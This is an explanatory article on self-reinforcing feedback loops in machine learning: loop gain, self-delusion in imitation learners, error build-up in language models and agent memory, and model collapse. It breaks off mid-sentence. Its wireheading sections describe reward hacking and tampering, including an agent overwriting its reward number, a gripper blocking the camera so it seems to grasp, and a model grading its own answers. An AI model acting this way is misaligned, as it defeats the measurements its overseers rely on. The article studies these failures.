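# Wireheading and self-reinforcing feedback in systems that learn from their own decisions

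## How a learner's outputs come back to it

Many machine-learning systems learn partly from the results of their own earlier behaviour. A recommender system trains on the clicks its recommendations drew. A language model takes the paragraph it has just produced as input, and a chatbot's developers train it on ratings of its answers. Such a system can repeat and strengthen what it already does, whether or not that is right. In the extreme case, which researchers call wireheading, it gains control of the signal used to evaluate it.

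Most of the vocabulary comes from *reinforcement learning*, which trains a system by trial and error to increase a number called the *reward*. The *policy* is the rule, usually a trained neural network, by which the system chooses its outputs or actions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat whose policy reads the room temperature and turns the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the policy turns the heater on and off at random. Over many rounds, training shifts it towards the choices that brought reward, until it turns the heater on in a cold room and leaves it off in a warm one.

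*Imitation learning* does without the score. An expert demonstrates the task, and the learning signal is the discrepancy between the expert's actions and the learner's, as Santana (2025) explains in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a network that already has general abilities, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. Developers of language models typically begin it with a round of imitation, on answers that someone has prepared. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out the limit of this: the model learns to reproduce the prepared answers, whereas reinforcement learning gives it feedback on answers of its own. With a fixed set of expert demonstrations, nothing the learner does can reach its training data. Once its outputs do reach the data or the score, there is a loop:

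policy → output → world or people → data or feedback → update → new policy

The policy produces an output that has some effect, such as a reader clicking, a borrower repaying, or a room warming up. Someone or something records the effect as an example or a score. Training then adjusts the policy to fit the record, and the adjusted policy produces the next output. If the adjustment makes the policy more likely to produce the same kind of output, the loop is *self-reinforcing*.

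*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) borrows a distinction from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems that change over time. A system is closed-loop if its output feeds back into some part of it, and open-loop otherwise. If the new training examples would have arrived whatever the system had decided, the system is open-loop, however often its developers retrain it. Such examples can be called *outside data*, meaning training data that the system did not produce, select or influence.

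### Three routes back

A learner's outputs return to it most quickly through its context. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it predicts each token from all the tokens before it, including its own. The network's policy stays the same, but its input now contains its earlier output, so the loop can close within seconds without an update stage. Pagan and colleagues describe a slower version in recommender systems, which treat the time a user has spent on an item as a sign of interest even though that time depends on what the system showed. Self-delusion, the error of treating one's own action as evidence about facts one has not observed, also arises in context.

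Outputs can also return as training data. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of an image-tagging model that learns from public photographs and their tags. Some users let the model tag their new photographs and post the results, while others go on tagging by hand. When the developers next gather photographs from the internet to update the model, they also gather the model's own tags. If it has been labelling female doctors as nurses, those errors enter the training data with nothing to distinguish them from human tags. Developers also produce a good deal of training data with AI systems on purpose. Lambert defines *synthetic data* as any training data that another AI system produced.

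The third route is feedback that scores the output. The standard case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. On the data route, training copies an output whether it was good or bad, whereas a score can make the output more or less likely. The result therefore depends heavily on where the score comes from.

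One product can contain all three loops. A chat assistant reads its earlier replies in the conversation. Users paste some of those replies into web pages that later enter training data, and users' ratings help train the next version. Pagan and colleagues note that coexisting loops can interact, producing more complex dynamics than any one loop would alone. Analyzing each loop separately first is still useful, because a measure that limits one, such as keeping machine-made tags out of a dataset, may do nothing for another.

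### Loop gain

How much a loop matters depends on how much of a deviation survives one trip around it. *Loop gain* is the factor by which one turn of the loop multiplies a small deviation in behaviour. If the deviation starts at *d*₀ and the gain is *g*, then after *n* turns it is

*dₙ* = *d*₀ × *gⁿ*

Suppose a news recommender gives 60 per cent of its slots to one topic where 50 per cent would match its readers' interests. The deviation is 10 percentage points, and five turns of the loop do the following to it:

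| Gain | Start | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 20.7 | 24.9 |

A deviation fades if each turn of the loop multiplies it by less than 1, grows if the factor is more than 1, and stays the same size if the factor is exactly 1. The difference between factors of 0.8 and 1.2 looks small on any single turn, so someone who watched only the first turn might well miss it.

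A fairly mundane design choice can determine which side of the line a system falls on. Taori and Hashimoto imagine a dataset of photographs of female healthcare workers, with twice as many nurses as doctors and nothing visible to tell them apart. A model that labels a random two thirds of new photographs "nurse" keeps the ratio the same, which is a gain of 1. A model that always picks the most likely label tags every new photograph "nurse", so the nurses' share of the data rises. Both models have learned the same thing from the same data and differ only in how they turn an uncertain prediction into a label.

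The formula describes a single deviation with no further errors added. If every turn adds a new error, a loop with gain below 1 can still hold a lasting bias, because new errors replace the old ones as they fade. With a gain of 0.8 and a new error of 2 points per turn, the deviation climbs towards 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 points and stays near that level.

At a constant gain of 1.2, the recommender's favoured topic would need more than 100 per cent of the slots by the ninth turn, so the gain has to drop before then. Pagan and colleagues point out that an amplifying loop is certain to run away only in a linear system, where responses stay proportional to their causes. Saturation, meaning that some quantity hits a ceiling, can bring the loop to a stable state. That state may still be a bad one, such as a recommender showing only one topic.

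The deviation in such a loop may be good or bad. Engineers call an amplifying loop "positive" and a damping one "negative", and Pagan and colleagues rightly complain that other writers use the same two words for welcome and unwelcome results. The thermostat learned through a loop that strengthened good choices. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes a similar benign loop in RLHF, where developers use the updated language model and more human feedback to refine the reward model, so that the answers and the scoring improve together.

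A damping loop can also help by reducing an error. In a simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a recommender estimated each user's interest in an item from past clicks. Two groups of users were equally interested on average, but the system initially underrated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. As new clicks came in, the estimates moved towards the true values, and after 50,000 steps the gap had almost disappeared. The simulation assumed that the new clicks recorded interest accurately, which is optimistic. As in the RLHF case, though, the feedback included information that the system had not generated itself.

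### From the rat's lever to the reward signal

The word "wireheading" goes back to experiments on rats. In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, were stimulating rats' brains through implanted electrodes when they noticed that the animals kept returning to the spot where they had received the current. They then trained rats to press a lever for it. In later experiments rats pressed several thousand times an hour, for days, and some passed up food to the point of starvation. The effect depended on where the electrodes were. In one 48-hour test, rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed until they were exhausted, while rats with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed sharply after four to eight hours. The brain's reward system normally responds to food, water and mating, but pressing the lever produced the response without any of them.

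The science-fiction writer Larry Niven coined the term "wireheading" in his 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy*. His wireheads have an implant that stimulates the brain's pleasure centre, and they mostly die because they stop looking after themselves. AI safety researchers later adopted the term. The earliest such work cited in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001).

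Eurisko, a program that evolved its own rules of thumb and graded them by their usefulness, had shown similar behaviour well before that. Around 1983, it gave its highest grade to a rule that did nothing except claim credit for the successes of other rules. In response, the programmers moved part of the code into a protected section that the rules could not alter.

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) describes an AI cleaning agent that receives more reward the less dirt it observes. The reward is a number in the agent's memory, so an agent able to inspect and modify itself could find that number and set it to the highest possible value, leaving the floor dirty. (Researchers have used formal models to work out when an ideal reward maximiser would do this.) The paper contrasts the cleaning agent with a program that was meant to play a boat-racing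 game but learned to circle one spot, repeatedly collecting a stray reward and never finishing the race. The program did this without tampering with the scoring, because its designers had chosen the wrong thing to score.

Both cases are *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend. *Wireheading*, also known as reward tampering, is reward hacking in which the system manipulates how its reward is measured. Africa and Ting also classify wireheading as a kind of reward hacking, but Majha and colleagues treat wireheading and "specification gaming", their name for what the boat did, as separate categories. They conjecture that these are the only two ways an agent's goals can diverge from its designer's.

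Africa and Ting argue that ordinary reward hacking calls for a better-specified reward, whereas wireheading calls for a design in which the system cannot gain control of its reward signal. Even a perfect definition of cleanliness would not help if an agent could overwrite the result.

The line between reward hacking and wireheading is less clear than the definitions suggest, though. Africa and Ting list as an example of reward hacking a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object, so that it seemed to have grasped the object. The gripper didn't change the scoring rule, but it made the camera view used for scoring misleading. Africa and Ting say wireheading includes interference with how rewards are "computed or observed", so the gripper seems to qualify as wireheading too.

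In wireheading, as in milder loops such as the image tagger's, the system's outputs help determine the signal it learns from. The tagger's influence is partial, because many people still tag by hand and a person who looks at a mislabelled photograph can see the error. A wireheading system also controls the measurement. Africa and Ting give a minimal example in which a language model writes an answer, grades it between 0 and 1, and receives that grade as its reward. Nonsense graded 1 earns the maximum reward, while a decent answer accurately graded 0.7 earns less. Training therefore makes higher grades more likely, regardless of the answer's quality, and the only limit is the top of the scale.

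## Taking one's own past actions as evidence

The loop through context, which needs no retraining, also occurs outside language models, for example in a robot controller that takes a record of its last few movements as input. The problem comes from what the network infers from that record.

A model that learns to predict human drivers will learn that braking suggests something is in the road, even when the camera shows nothing. This inference is sound as long as the person who braked could see the road. But developers often turn a predictive model into an actor by having it do whatever it predicts an expert would do next. The record of past actions then fills with the model's own choices, and the model draws the same conclusions from its guesses as it would from an expert's informed decisions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) isolates this error, called self-delusion,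 in a puzzle with two boxes.

### The prize and the frog

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of the expert's games, which show the box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, *a* the box the player opens, and *o* its contents. The model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

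As a spectator, the model does well. If the expert opens box 1, the prize must be in box 1. Now let the model play. It has no information about θ, so it predicts either action with probability ½ and picks one at random, say box 1. It then updates on that action by Bayes' rule, as it would on the expert's:

P(θ = 1 | *a* = 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

The model now predicts the prize with certainty, but it wins only half the time. If it had picked box 2, it would have predicted the prize there with equal certainty.

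The 1 and the 0 in the formula are the culprits. They are the probabilities that the *expert* opens box 1 when the prize is there and when it isn't. The model's own choice was a coin toss, just as likely in either case. Causal inference has a notation for this, the do-operator: do(*a*) marks an action as an intervention, meaning that it did not come about through its usual causes and so says nothing about them. With the coin toss in place of the expert's probabilities, the calculation becomes

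P(θ = 1 | do(*a* = 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

Once the box is open, the player can also use the outcome *o*. The two ways of updating are then

conditioning: P(θ | *a*, *o*) = P(θ) P(*a* | θ) P(*o* | θ, *a*) / Σ P(θ′) P(*a* | θ′) P(*o* | θ′, *a*)

intervening: P(θ | do(*a*), *o*) = P(θ) P(*o* | θ, *a*) / Σ P(θ′) P(*o* | θ′, *a*)

where the sums run over every possible value θ′. The only difference is the factor P(*a* | θ), the likelihood of the system's own action. If the system chose without seeing θ, that likelihood is the same for every θ and cancels. The system can still learn from what its action led to, but the mere fact that it acted tells it nothing.

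Suppose the model opens box 1 and finds the frog. Treating its choice of box as an intervention gives the right answer, that the prize is in box 2. Conditioning on the choice gives 0/0, because no one found a frog in the expert's games.

More data would not help, since the model has already learned the expert's games perfectly, but seeing θ would. If the model observes where the prize is before it acts, its action adds no information about θ and the two formulas agree. Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to be negligible where observations reveal most of what the expert knew, and serious where observations are ambiguous and the system cannot gather more.

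### How an early guess becomes a habit

The system acts only once in the box puzzle, so the same team studied repeated actions with a five-armed bandit, a standard reinforcement learning exercise involving five slot machines with unknown payouts. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and each of the others 25 per cent. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The system imitates this expert for twenty rounds without knowing which arm is best.

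The team ran the system three times treating its past actions as ordinary evidence and three times treating them as interventions. Arm 1 was the best arm in every run.

| Past actions treated as | Arms chosen in rounds 1 to 20 | Pulls of arm 1 in the last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 34333 33333 33333 33333 | 0 |
| Evidence | 21212 11111 11111 11111 | 10 |
| Evidence | 55222 25241 22222 22225 | 0 |
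| Intervention | 14431 11531 11411 11111 | 9 |
| Intervention | 54534 53323 11155 11111 | 8 |
| Intervention | 21115 45414 51111 14111 | 8 |

When the system counted its past actions as evidence, it settled on one of its early choices, and in two of three runs that choice was poor. In the third run, it pulled arm 1 in the tenth round and won, then returned to arm 2 for the next nine rounds and won three of them.

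The stated probabilities explain why losses did so little to correct the system. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, so each of the system's own pulls multiplies that arm's odds against any other by 6. A loss is three times as likely on a poor arm as on the best one, so it divides those odds by 3. A losing pull therefore still doubles the odds. When the system treats its pulls as interventions, the factor of 6 disappears. A win then triples the odds and a loss cuts them to a third, so the system soon stops pulling a poor arm, which loses three times in four.

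Six runs illustrate the effect but are too few to measure it. The streaks are also longer than the stated probabilities make likely, since even a system certain that arm 3 was best should pull another arm four times in ten. The direction of the effect, however, follows from the arithmetic alone.

### Mistaking who will make the next move

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, describe a related confusion in which the hidden fact concerns the player rather than the world. A model that has learned from many players treats each move as a clue to who is playing, and so to how well the rest of the game will go. These clues are misleading when the model itself is playing. They call the resulting mismatch between the player the model predicts and the player it actually is "predictor-policy incoherence".

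In one example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Choosing three diamonds always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player chooses next, and starting with a diamond but later choosing a heart always loses. Diamond is therefore the best opening for a player who can stick to the plan of choosing three diamonds.

Suppose the model learns from players who choose at random. All eight sequences are equally common. The one with three diamonds contributes ⅛ to the overall chance of winning, while the four that start with a heart contribute 4 × ⅛ × ½ = ¼. Among winning games, then, the share that opened with a diamond is

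P(diamond | reward) = ⅛ / (⅛ + ¼) = ⅓

Developers can prompt such a model to play a winning game by placing a marker of success at the start of the sequence. The model then opens with a diamond only a third of the time, because random players usually fail to win after that opening. With the success marker in place, however, the model would always follow a diamond with two more, which is the only way to win from there.

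Here, training the model on its own behaviour repairs the fault. Let the model play many games, keep the ones it wins, and train on those. If it opens with a diamond with probability *p*, it wins all of those games and half of the rest, so the share of diamond openings in the next round of training is

*p*′ = *p* / (*p* + ½(1 − *p*)) = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

The better opening's share rises from ⅓ to ½, then ⅔, then ⅘, with its odds doubling each time. Like the bandit loop, this loop amplifies a behaviour, but here the behaviour is good because the rules of the game determine which sequences are kept. If the developers instead trained the model on all its games, won or lost, and sampled from it without asking for a win, the share would stay at ⅓.

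Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this process leads to an optimal policy in games of fixed length with a win-or-lose reward at the end, provided the initial policy gives every action some chance of being chosen. They also show that retraining removes self-delusion, because the new data contain the model's guesses together with what actually followed.

Both claims were tested on small games. In one, the player had to open a lock by setting fifteen switches to match a code. The first ten settings were always the same, while the last five changed from game to game and were known only to the experts in the training data. After the model trained on its own attempts, with the failures labelled as failures, a measure of its misplaced confidence that the lock would open fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only slightly, from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent.

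In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of training on the model's own games raised its average score when moving first from 0.71 to 0.83, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. The measured mismatch between the model with and without the instruction to win fell after the first round and rose after the second. This is consistent with the proof, which shows only that the mismatch disappears in the limit, but two rounds were evidently too few to show that happening.

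### Imitators that copy themselves

Imitation learning has a cruder version of the same failure, in which the learner repeats its previous action. Suppose a human driver's pedal positions are recorded many times a second, and 98 per cent of the samples match the one before. A learner that can see the previous action can then score 98 per cent on the recording by copying it and ignoring the road. If that learner is put in charge of a stationary car, the car stays where it is, because the learner's previous action was to do nothing and it keeps copying that.

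Researchers call this the copycat problem. In the recording, the previous action predicts the next one because the driver's reasons for acting usually last longer than a fraction of a second. Once the learner drives, the previous action is its own output and no longer reflects the driver's reasons. If the learner only copies its previous action, the loop gain is exactly 1, so the car repeats its first mistake without correcting or amplifying it.

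*Causal confusion* is the broader term for relying on something that accompanies the expert's action without being a reason for it. For example, if a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, a learner trained on recordings that show the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. This rule fits the recordings very well but is useless on the road, because the light comes on only after the car has begun to brake. Hiding the dashboard would make the learner a better driver, even though it would predict the recorded driver's actions less accurately.

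A well-known remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011. The learner acts, and the expert states what they would have done in each situation the learner reached. The learner then trains again with those answers added to its data, and the process repeats. The stationary car now produces examples in which the previous action was "do nothing" and the right answer is "accelerate". Copying the previous action is wrong in those examples, so training discourages it.

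DAgger was originally meant to solve a different problem, in which a learner's small errors lead it into situations missing from the demonstrations, where it makes larger errors. Ortega and colleagues point out that this problem shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, whereas self-delusion remains however capable the learner is and however much data it has. The learner cannot work out where the prize is from any number of recorded games.

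Their own remedy, "counterfactual teaching", also consults a live expert. At each step the learner predicts what the expert would do, then samples its own action from that prediction. The game continues from the learner's action, while the training penalty depends on the probability the learner gave to the expert's action. A learner trained this way learns to treat its past actions as interventions. But the expert must know the hidden fact and be available throughout training.

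Often the learner has only recordings of an expert. If the learner opens box 1 and the recorded expert opened box 2, the recording cannot show how the game would have continued from box 1. Switching to another recording that starts with box 1 doesn't help, because the prize may have been somewhere else in that game. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues regarded learning to act from recordings alone as an open problem, and concluded that it would require some assumptions about what the expert might have known.

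### Language models that read their own mistakes

When people write, they draw on knowledge they leave out of the text, such as what they have read or what they intend. A language model learns from the text, so it is in much the same position as the model that learned from the box expert. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a question about a research paper and guesses, without knowing who wrote it, that the author is "Maxwell". The name is then part of the context. In human writing, a confident statement of authorship usually means the writer has checked, so the model's later predictions treat Maxwell as the author.

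In principle, the model should treat its own words as interventions and only other people's words as evidence. An ordinary sequence model handles all the tokens in its context the same way, but Ortega and colleagues note that a token the model generated needs different treatment from an identical token that came from elsewhere. Three earlier tokens with two possible values each give 8 possible histories, or 64 if each token can also come from either source. Labels that show whose turn it is could help a chatbot make the distinction, but only if its training teaches it to use them that way.

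The best experimental evidence concerns errors in long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, began by distinguishing two ways such tasks can fail. The first involves no feedback. If a model gets each step right with a constant probability *p*, it completes *t* steps without a mistake with probability *pᵗ*, which at 99 per cent accuracy drops below one half after 69 steps. The second is a self-reinforcing loop, which would make *p* fall as errors accumulate.

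The task was simple enough to leave few other sources of error. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors.

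To test whether earlier errors were lowering accuracy, the team rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. They counted a new answer as correct if it correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old error did not automatically count as a new one. With a clean history, the smaller models were still somewhat less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which the team attributed to the length of the context. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. The histories were equally long, so length cannot explain this further drop.

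Larger models had the same problem. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they got worse as it filled with errors. The team suggests that this decline comes from a useful skill, the ability of language models to learn from examples in their context. A history full of wrong sums is a set of examples of getting sums wrong. In terms of the box puzzle, the hidden θ would be how careful the writer is, and each mistake would count as evidence that the writer is careless. This is similar to the confusion in the card game, where the model misjudged the player.

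Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest two causes. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern, and the models did not see their earlier reasoning when they began a new turn. Limiting the context to the last few turns helped models that did not reason, but this suits only tasks where older turns don't matter. Asking models to check their previous total first had mixed results, because checking used up context and introduced new errors.

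Because adding numbers is far from what people use these systems for, the team also read annotated failures from three more realistic tests of AI agents, looking for cases in which an agent kept building on an earlier mistake. They roughly estimated that such cases made up 20 per cent of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33 per cent on WebShop, a simulated shop, and 48 per cent on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world. They admit that it is hard to say objectively which step in such a task was wrong, so the figures show little more than that the pattern is common.

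### Text that gets stuck

Repetition is the most visible form of this loop. A phrase that has occurred twice in a text is more likely to occur a third time, and each new occurrence strengthens the pattern. In ordinary language models, the repeated words build up in the context.

In *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a loop in which the feedback is easier to adjust. A diffusion language model starts with random noise and refines a whole passage over many steps. In the ELF models they studied, each step also receives the previous step's prediction of the finished text. Repetition increased as they gradually strengthened this feedback, and a model trained without it hardly repeated itself.

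In the smallest ELF model, 7.28 per cent of four-word sequences had already appeared in the same text. Ninety per cent of its texts exceeded a repetition threshold that only 5 per cent of BBC news articles exceeded. A common automatic measure of text quality, which rewards predictable text, gave the repetitive passages better scores. The researchers identified the component of the feedback that distinguished repetitive texts from others and subtracted it at every step. This reduced the share of repeated sequences to 4.48 per cent with little effect on grammar, but 74 per cent of the texts still exceeded the threshold.

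They also estimated the gain of the loop near the repetitive state and found it to be below 1. A gain is always relative to some reference state, and a gain below 1 makes deviations from that state fade, which is good only if the state itself is good. Here the reference state is repetition, so departures from repetition fade and the text stays stuck.

*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) shows the two regimes in an artificial loop. After a fixed prompt, a language model repeatedly received a weighted average of its possible next words instead of a single chosen word. Depending on the settings, the loop either fell into repeating text or wandered chaotically. Jones then changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which slightly alters how numbers are rounded. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops, where tiny differences grow, and in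 7 of 192 repeating ones, where they mostly die out. These proportions do not carry over to chatbots, because ordinary text generation has a growing context and is a different system.

### Agents that follow their own records

Errors in one conversation usually do not carry over to later ones. However, many AI agents store records of earlier tasks outside the network. When a new task arrives, the agent retrieves records of similar tasks and uses them as examples. An output can therefore influence behaviour long after the conversation that produced it, even though the network's weights do not change.

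Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested how stored examples of past tasks affected three agents. One answered clinicians' questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on networked devices. The more closely a new task resembled one retrieved from memory, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output. This helps if the old output was right, but if it was wrong, the agent tended to repeat the error, and storing the new output gave later tasks another bad example to follow.

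The researchers compared four rules for what to store. All began with the same small set of examples.

| What the agent stored | Health records, accuracy (%) | Driving, success rate (%) | Network attacks, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Every output | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Outputs that a language model approved | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Outputs that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

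Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new for all three agents, although the difference was tiny for network attacks. The strict check gave the best results throughout. It stood in for a human reviewer and added information the agent could not have supplied itself. Approval by a language model was far less reliable. It nearly doubled accuracy on health records but left the driving agent performing worse than when it started.

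Some designers would rather store general lessons than whole records. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, notes that agents tend strongly to follow past successes, and that even a corrected record can lead to errors when the new situation differs slightly. A general rule leaves out the incidental details, but it also leaves out the evidence someone might later use to question it.

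*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, October 2026) described how a bad rule might keep affecting an agent after the rule is deleted. The agent follows the rule during a task, and the resulting mistakes enter the record of that task. When the agent later draws lessons from the record, it may derive the same rule again. Deleting the original rule does not change the records it shaped or the rules derived from them.

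Their evidence for this is an association between errors in older and newer rules, which could also arise if the model is prone to the same mistake each time. The comparison of memory designs is more informative. In seven of the nine combinations of three language models and three sets of tasks, agents that retrieved both records and stored rules did worse than agents that retrieved only records. With Llama-4-Scout on a set of science tasks, the success rate was 7.2 per cent with both and 20.0 per cent with records alone.

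Wang and colleagues propose keeping the records, writing new guidance for each task when it seems useful, and discarding that guidance after the task. Compared with seven other designs, this method had the highest success rate in seven of the nine cases. The method also learns from past results when to write guidance and what kind to write, so discarding the guidance may not fully explain the result. Discarding guidance keeps it from directly affecting later tasks, but a mistake the agent makes while following it still enters the records, which the agent uses to write its next guidance.

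## Retraining on one's own outputs

Records in an agent's memory affect its behaviour only when the agent retrieves them. Training a model on its own outputs, by contrast, changes its weights and can affect everything it does afterwards. Copying alone does not make a bias grow with each round of training.

Language models usually train to reduce *cross-entropy*, a penalty of −log *p* for each token, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose "rain" follows a certain phrase in 30 per cent of the training examples. The average penalty is then lowest if the model gives "rain" a probability of exactly 30 per cent. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, writes the consequence as an identity. If *Pₜ* is the model's distribution over next tokens after round *t*, and *Qₜ* is the distribution in the data for the next round, then ideal retraining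 gives

*Pₜ₊₁* = *Qₜ*

If a model is retrained only on its own samples, the data distribution *Qₜ* equals the model's distribution *Pₜ*, so retraining does not change the model. Any bias stays the same size, which means the loop gain is exactly 1.

This assumes that the samples reflect the model's full distribution. Many systems generate text at a reduced *temperature*, which favours likely tokens. Sampling at temperature *T* raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/*T*. With *T* = 0.8, a token that the model prefers by 60 to 40 appears about 62 per cent of the time. If each round of training reproduced the sampled frequencies exactly, the figure would reach 98 per cent after ten rounds. The loop then amplifies whatever is already common, as it did with the image tagger that always chose the most likely label.

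### Rare outputs disappear first

Training sets are also finite, so rare outputs can disappear by chance. Suppose a model uses a certain expression in one text out of a thousand, and its developers collect a thousand of its texts for the next round. The chance that none of them contains the expression is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. In that case, a model that copied the frequencies exactly would never use the expression again. If the expression happened to appear twice, it would become twice as common. These errors cancel on average, but an output whose frequency reaches zero cannot come back, so variety shrinks over time. Real networks generalise from similar texts and may not lose an expression completely, which slows the process.

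Smaller samples vary more by chance. If half of a model's outputs have some trait, chance typically shifts that share by about 9 percentage points in a sample of 30 and by less than 2 points in a sample of 1,000.

The decline in models repeatedly trained on generated data is usually called *model collapse*. A 2024 article in *Nature* by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the term widely known, and the same year Sina Alemohammad and colleagues described similar loops as "self-consuming". Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues soon responded, finding that collapse could be avoided by keeping the original real data and adding synthetic data to it.

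*Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) reports that researchers still disagree about how severe the effect is and whether it is inevitable. It interprets the overall evidence as suggesting that models gradually get worse without enough high-quality data. This is much narrower than the claim that generated text on the internet will ruin future models, because developers seldom train on generated text alone.

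### How a little outside data helps

Hardt works out what happens when each new training set mixes real data with samples from the latest model. Let *P*\* be the distribution of the real data and λ the share that the model generated. After *t* rounds,

*Pₜ* − *P*\* = λᵗ (*P₀* − *P*\*)

The loop gain is λ. With 90 per cent generated data (λ = 0.9), a deviation halves roughly every seven rounds, and about 4 per cent of it is left after 30 rounds. The deviation still shrinks to zero if the share of real data falls slowly enough over successive rounds, for example as ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. If the share instead halves each round (½, ¼, ⅛ and so on), about 29 per cent of the deviation remains permanently.

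Correction is much slower when developers keep all their old data, because each new batch of real data is a smaller share of the growing pool. If every addition to the pool is 10 per cent real, then under Hardt's formula the remaining deviation shrinks in proportion to *t*^(−0.1), so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. This slowness helps if the pool started with good data, because a large stock of human text also makes it hard for new errors to take hold.

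These results describe ideal training with no sampling error. They also assume that nobody picks which of the model's outputs to keep.

### What selection changes

In practice people choose. Users post the answers they like and delete the rest, and developers train on outputs that raters or automatic tests approved. The *selection ratio*, *k*, is how many times likelier an output with a given trait is to be kept than one without it. A simple model, offered here as an illustration and not as a published result, shows what this does. If a share *p* of outputs has the trait and training copies the selected outputs exactly, the next share is

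*p*′ = *kp* / (1 − *p* + *kp*)

which means that the odds of the trait, *p* / (1 − *p*), multiply by *k* each round. The card-playing model that trained on its winning games followed the same formula with *k* = 2. The table starts with a trait in 10 per cent of outputs.

| Selection ratio | Start | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
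| 1.1 | 10% | 12% | 15% | 22% | 43% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 20% | 46% | 87% | 99.7% |

A ratio of 1.5 is not extreme. It would arise if raters approved 60 per cent of flattering answers and 40 per cent of the others.

Now let a share *a* of each training set be outside data that never show the trait. The selected outputs make up the remaining 1 − *a*, so

*p*′ = (1 − *a*) *kp* / (1 − *p* + *kp*)

While the trait is rare, the denominator is close to 1 and the loop gain is (1 − *a*)*k*. The trait dies out only if that product is below 1, or in other words if *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*k*. (At exactly 1 it also fades, but extremely slowly.) For *k* = 1.5 the threshold is one third. With less outside data than that, the trait settles at a share of ((1 − *a*)*k* − 1) / (*k* − 1):

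| Outside data in each round | Long-run share of the trait, *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 70% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 30% | 10% |
| More than 33.3% | 0% |

Without selection, *k* is 1 and any fixed share of outside data is enough, which agrees with Hardt's result. With *k* = 1.5, a training set with 10 per cent real data would still leave the trait in most outputs. So the finding that a little real data is enough doesn't apply to a loop in which people or programs favour some outputs.

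The model's main weakness is that it treats *k* as constant. Raters who like a friendly answer may dislike a gushing one, in which case *k* falls as the trait grows and the loop settles earlier. *k* could also rise, for example if users grow used to the system's style, and it may have little to do with quality if the system scores its own answers.

### Seven traits through repeated training

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, put such loops to the test. ("Idempotent" describes an operation that has no further effect when repeated.) They first trained a language model on a small set of examples showing a particular trait, then trained each new model on the outputs of the one before. The seven traits were:

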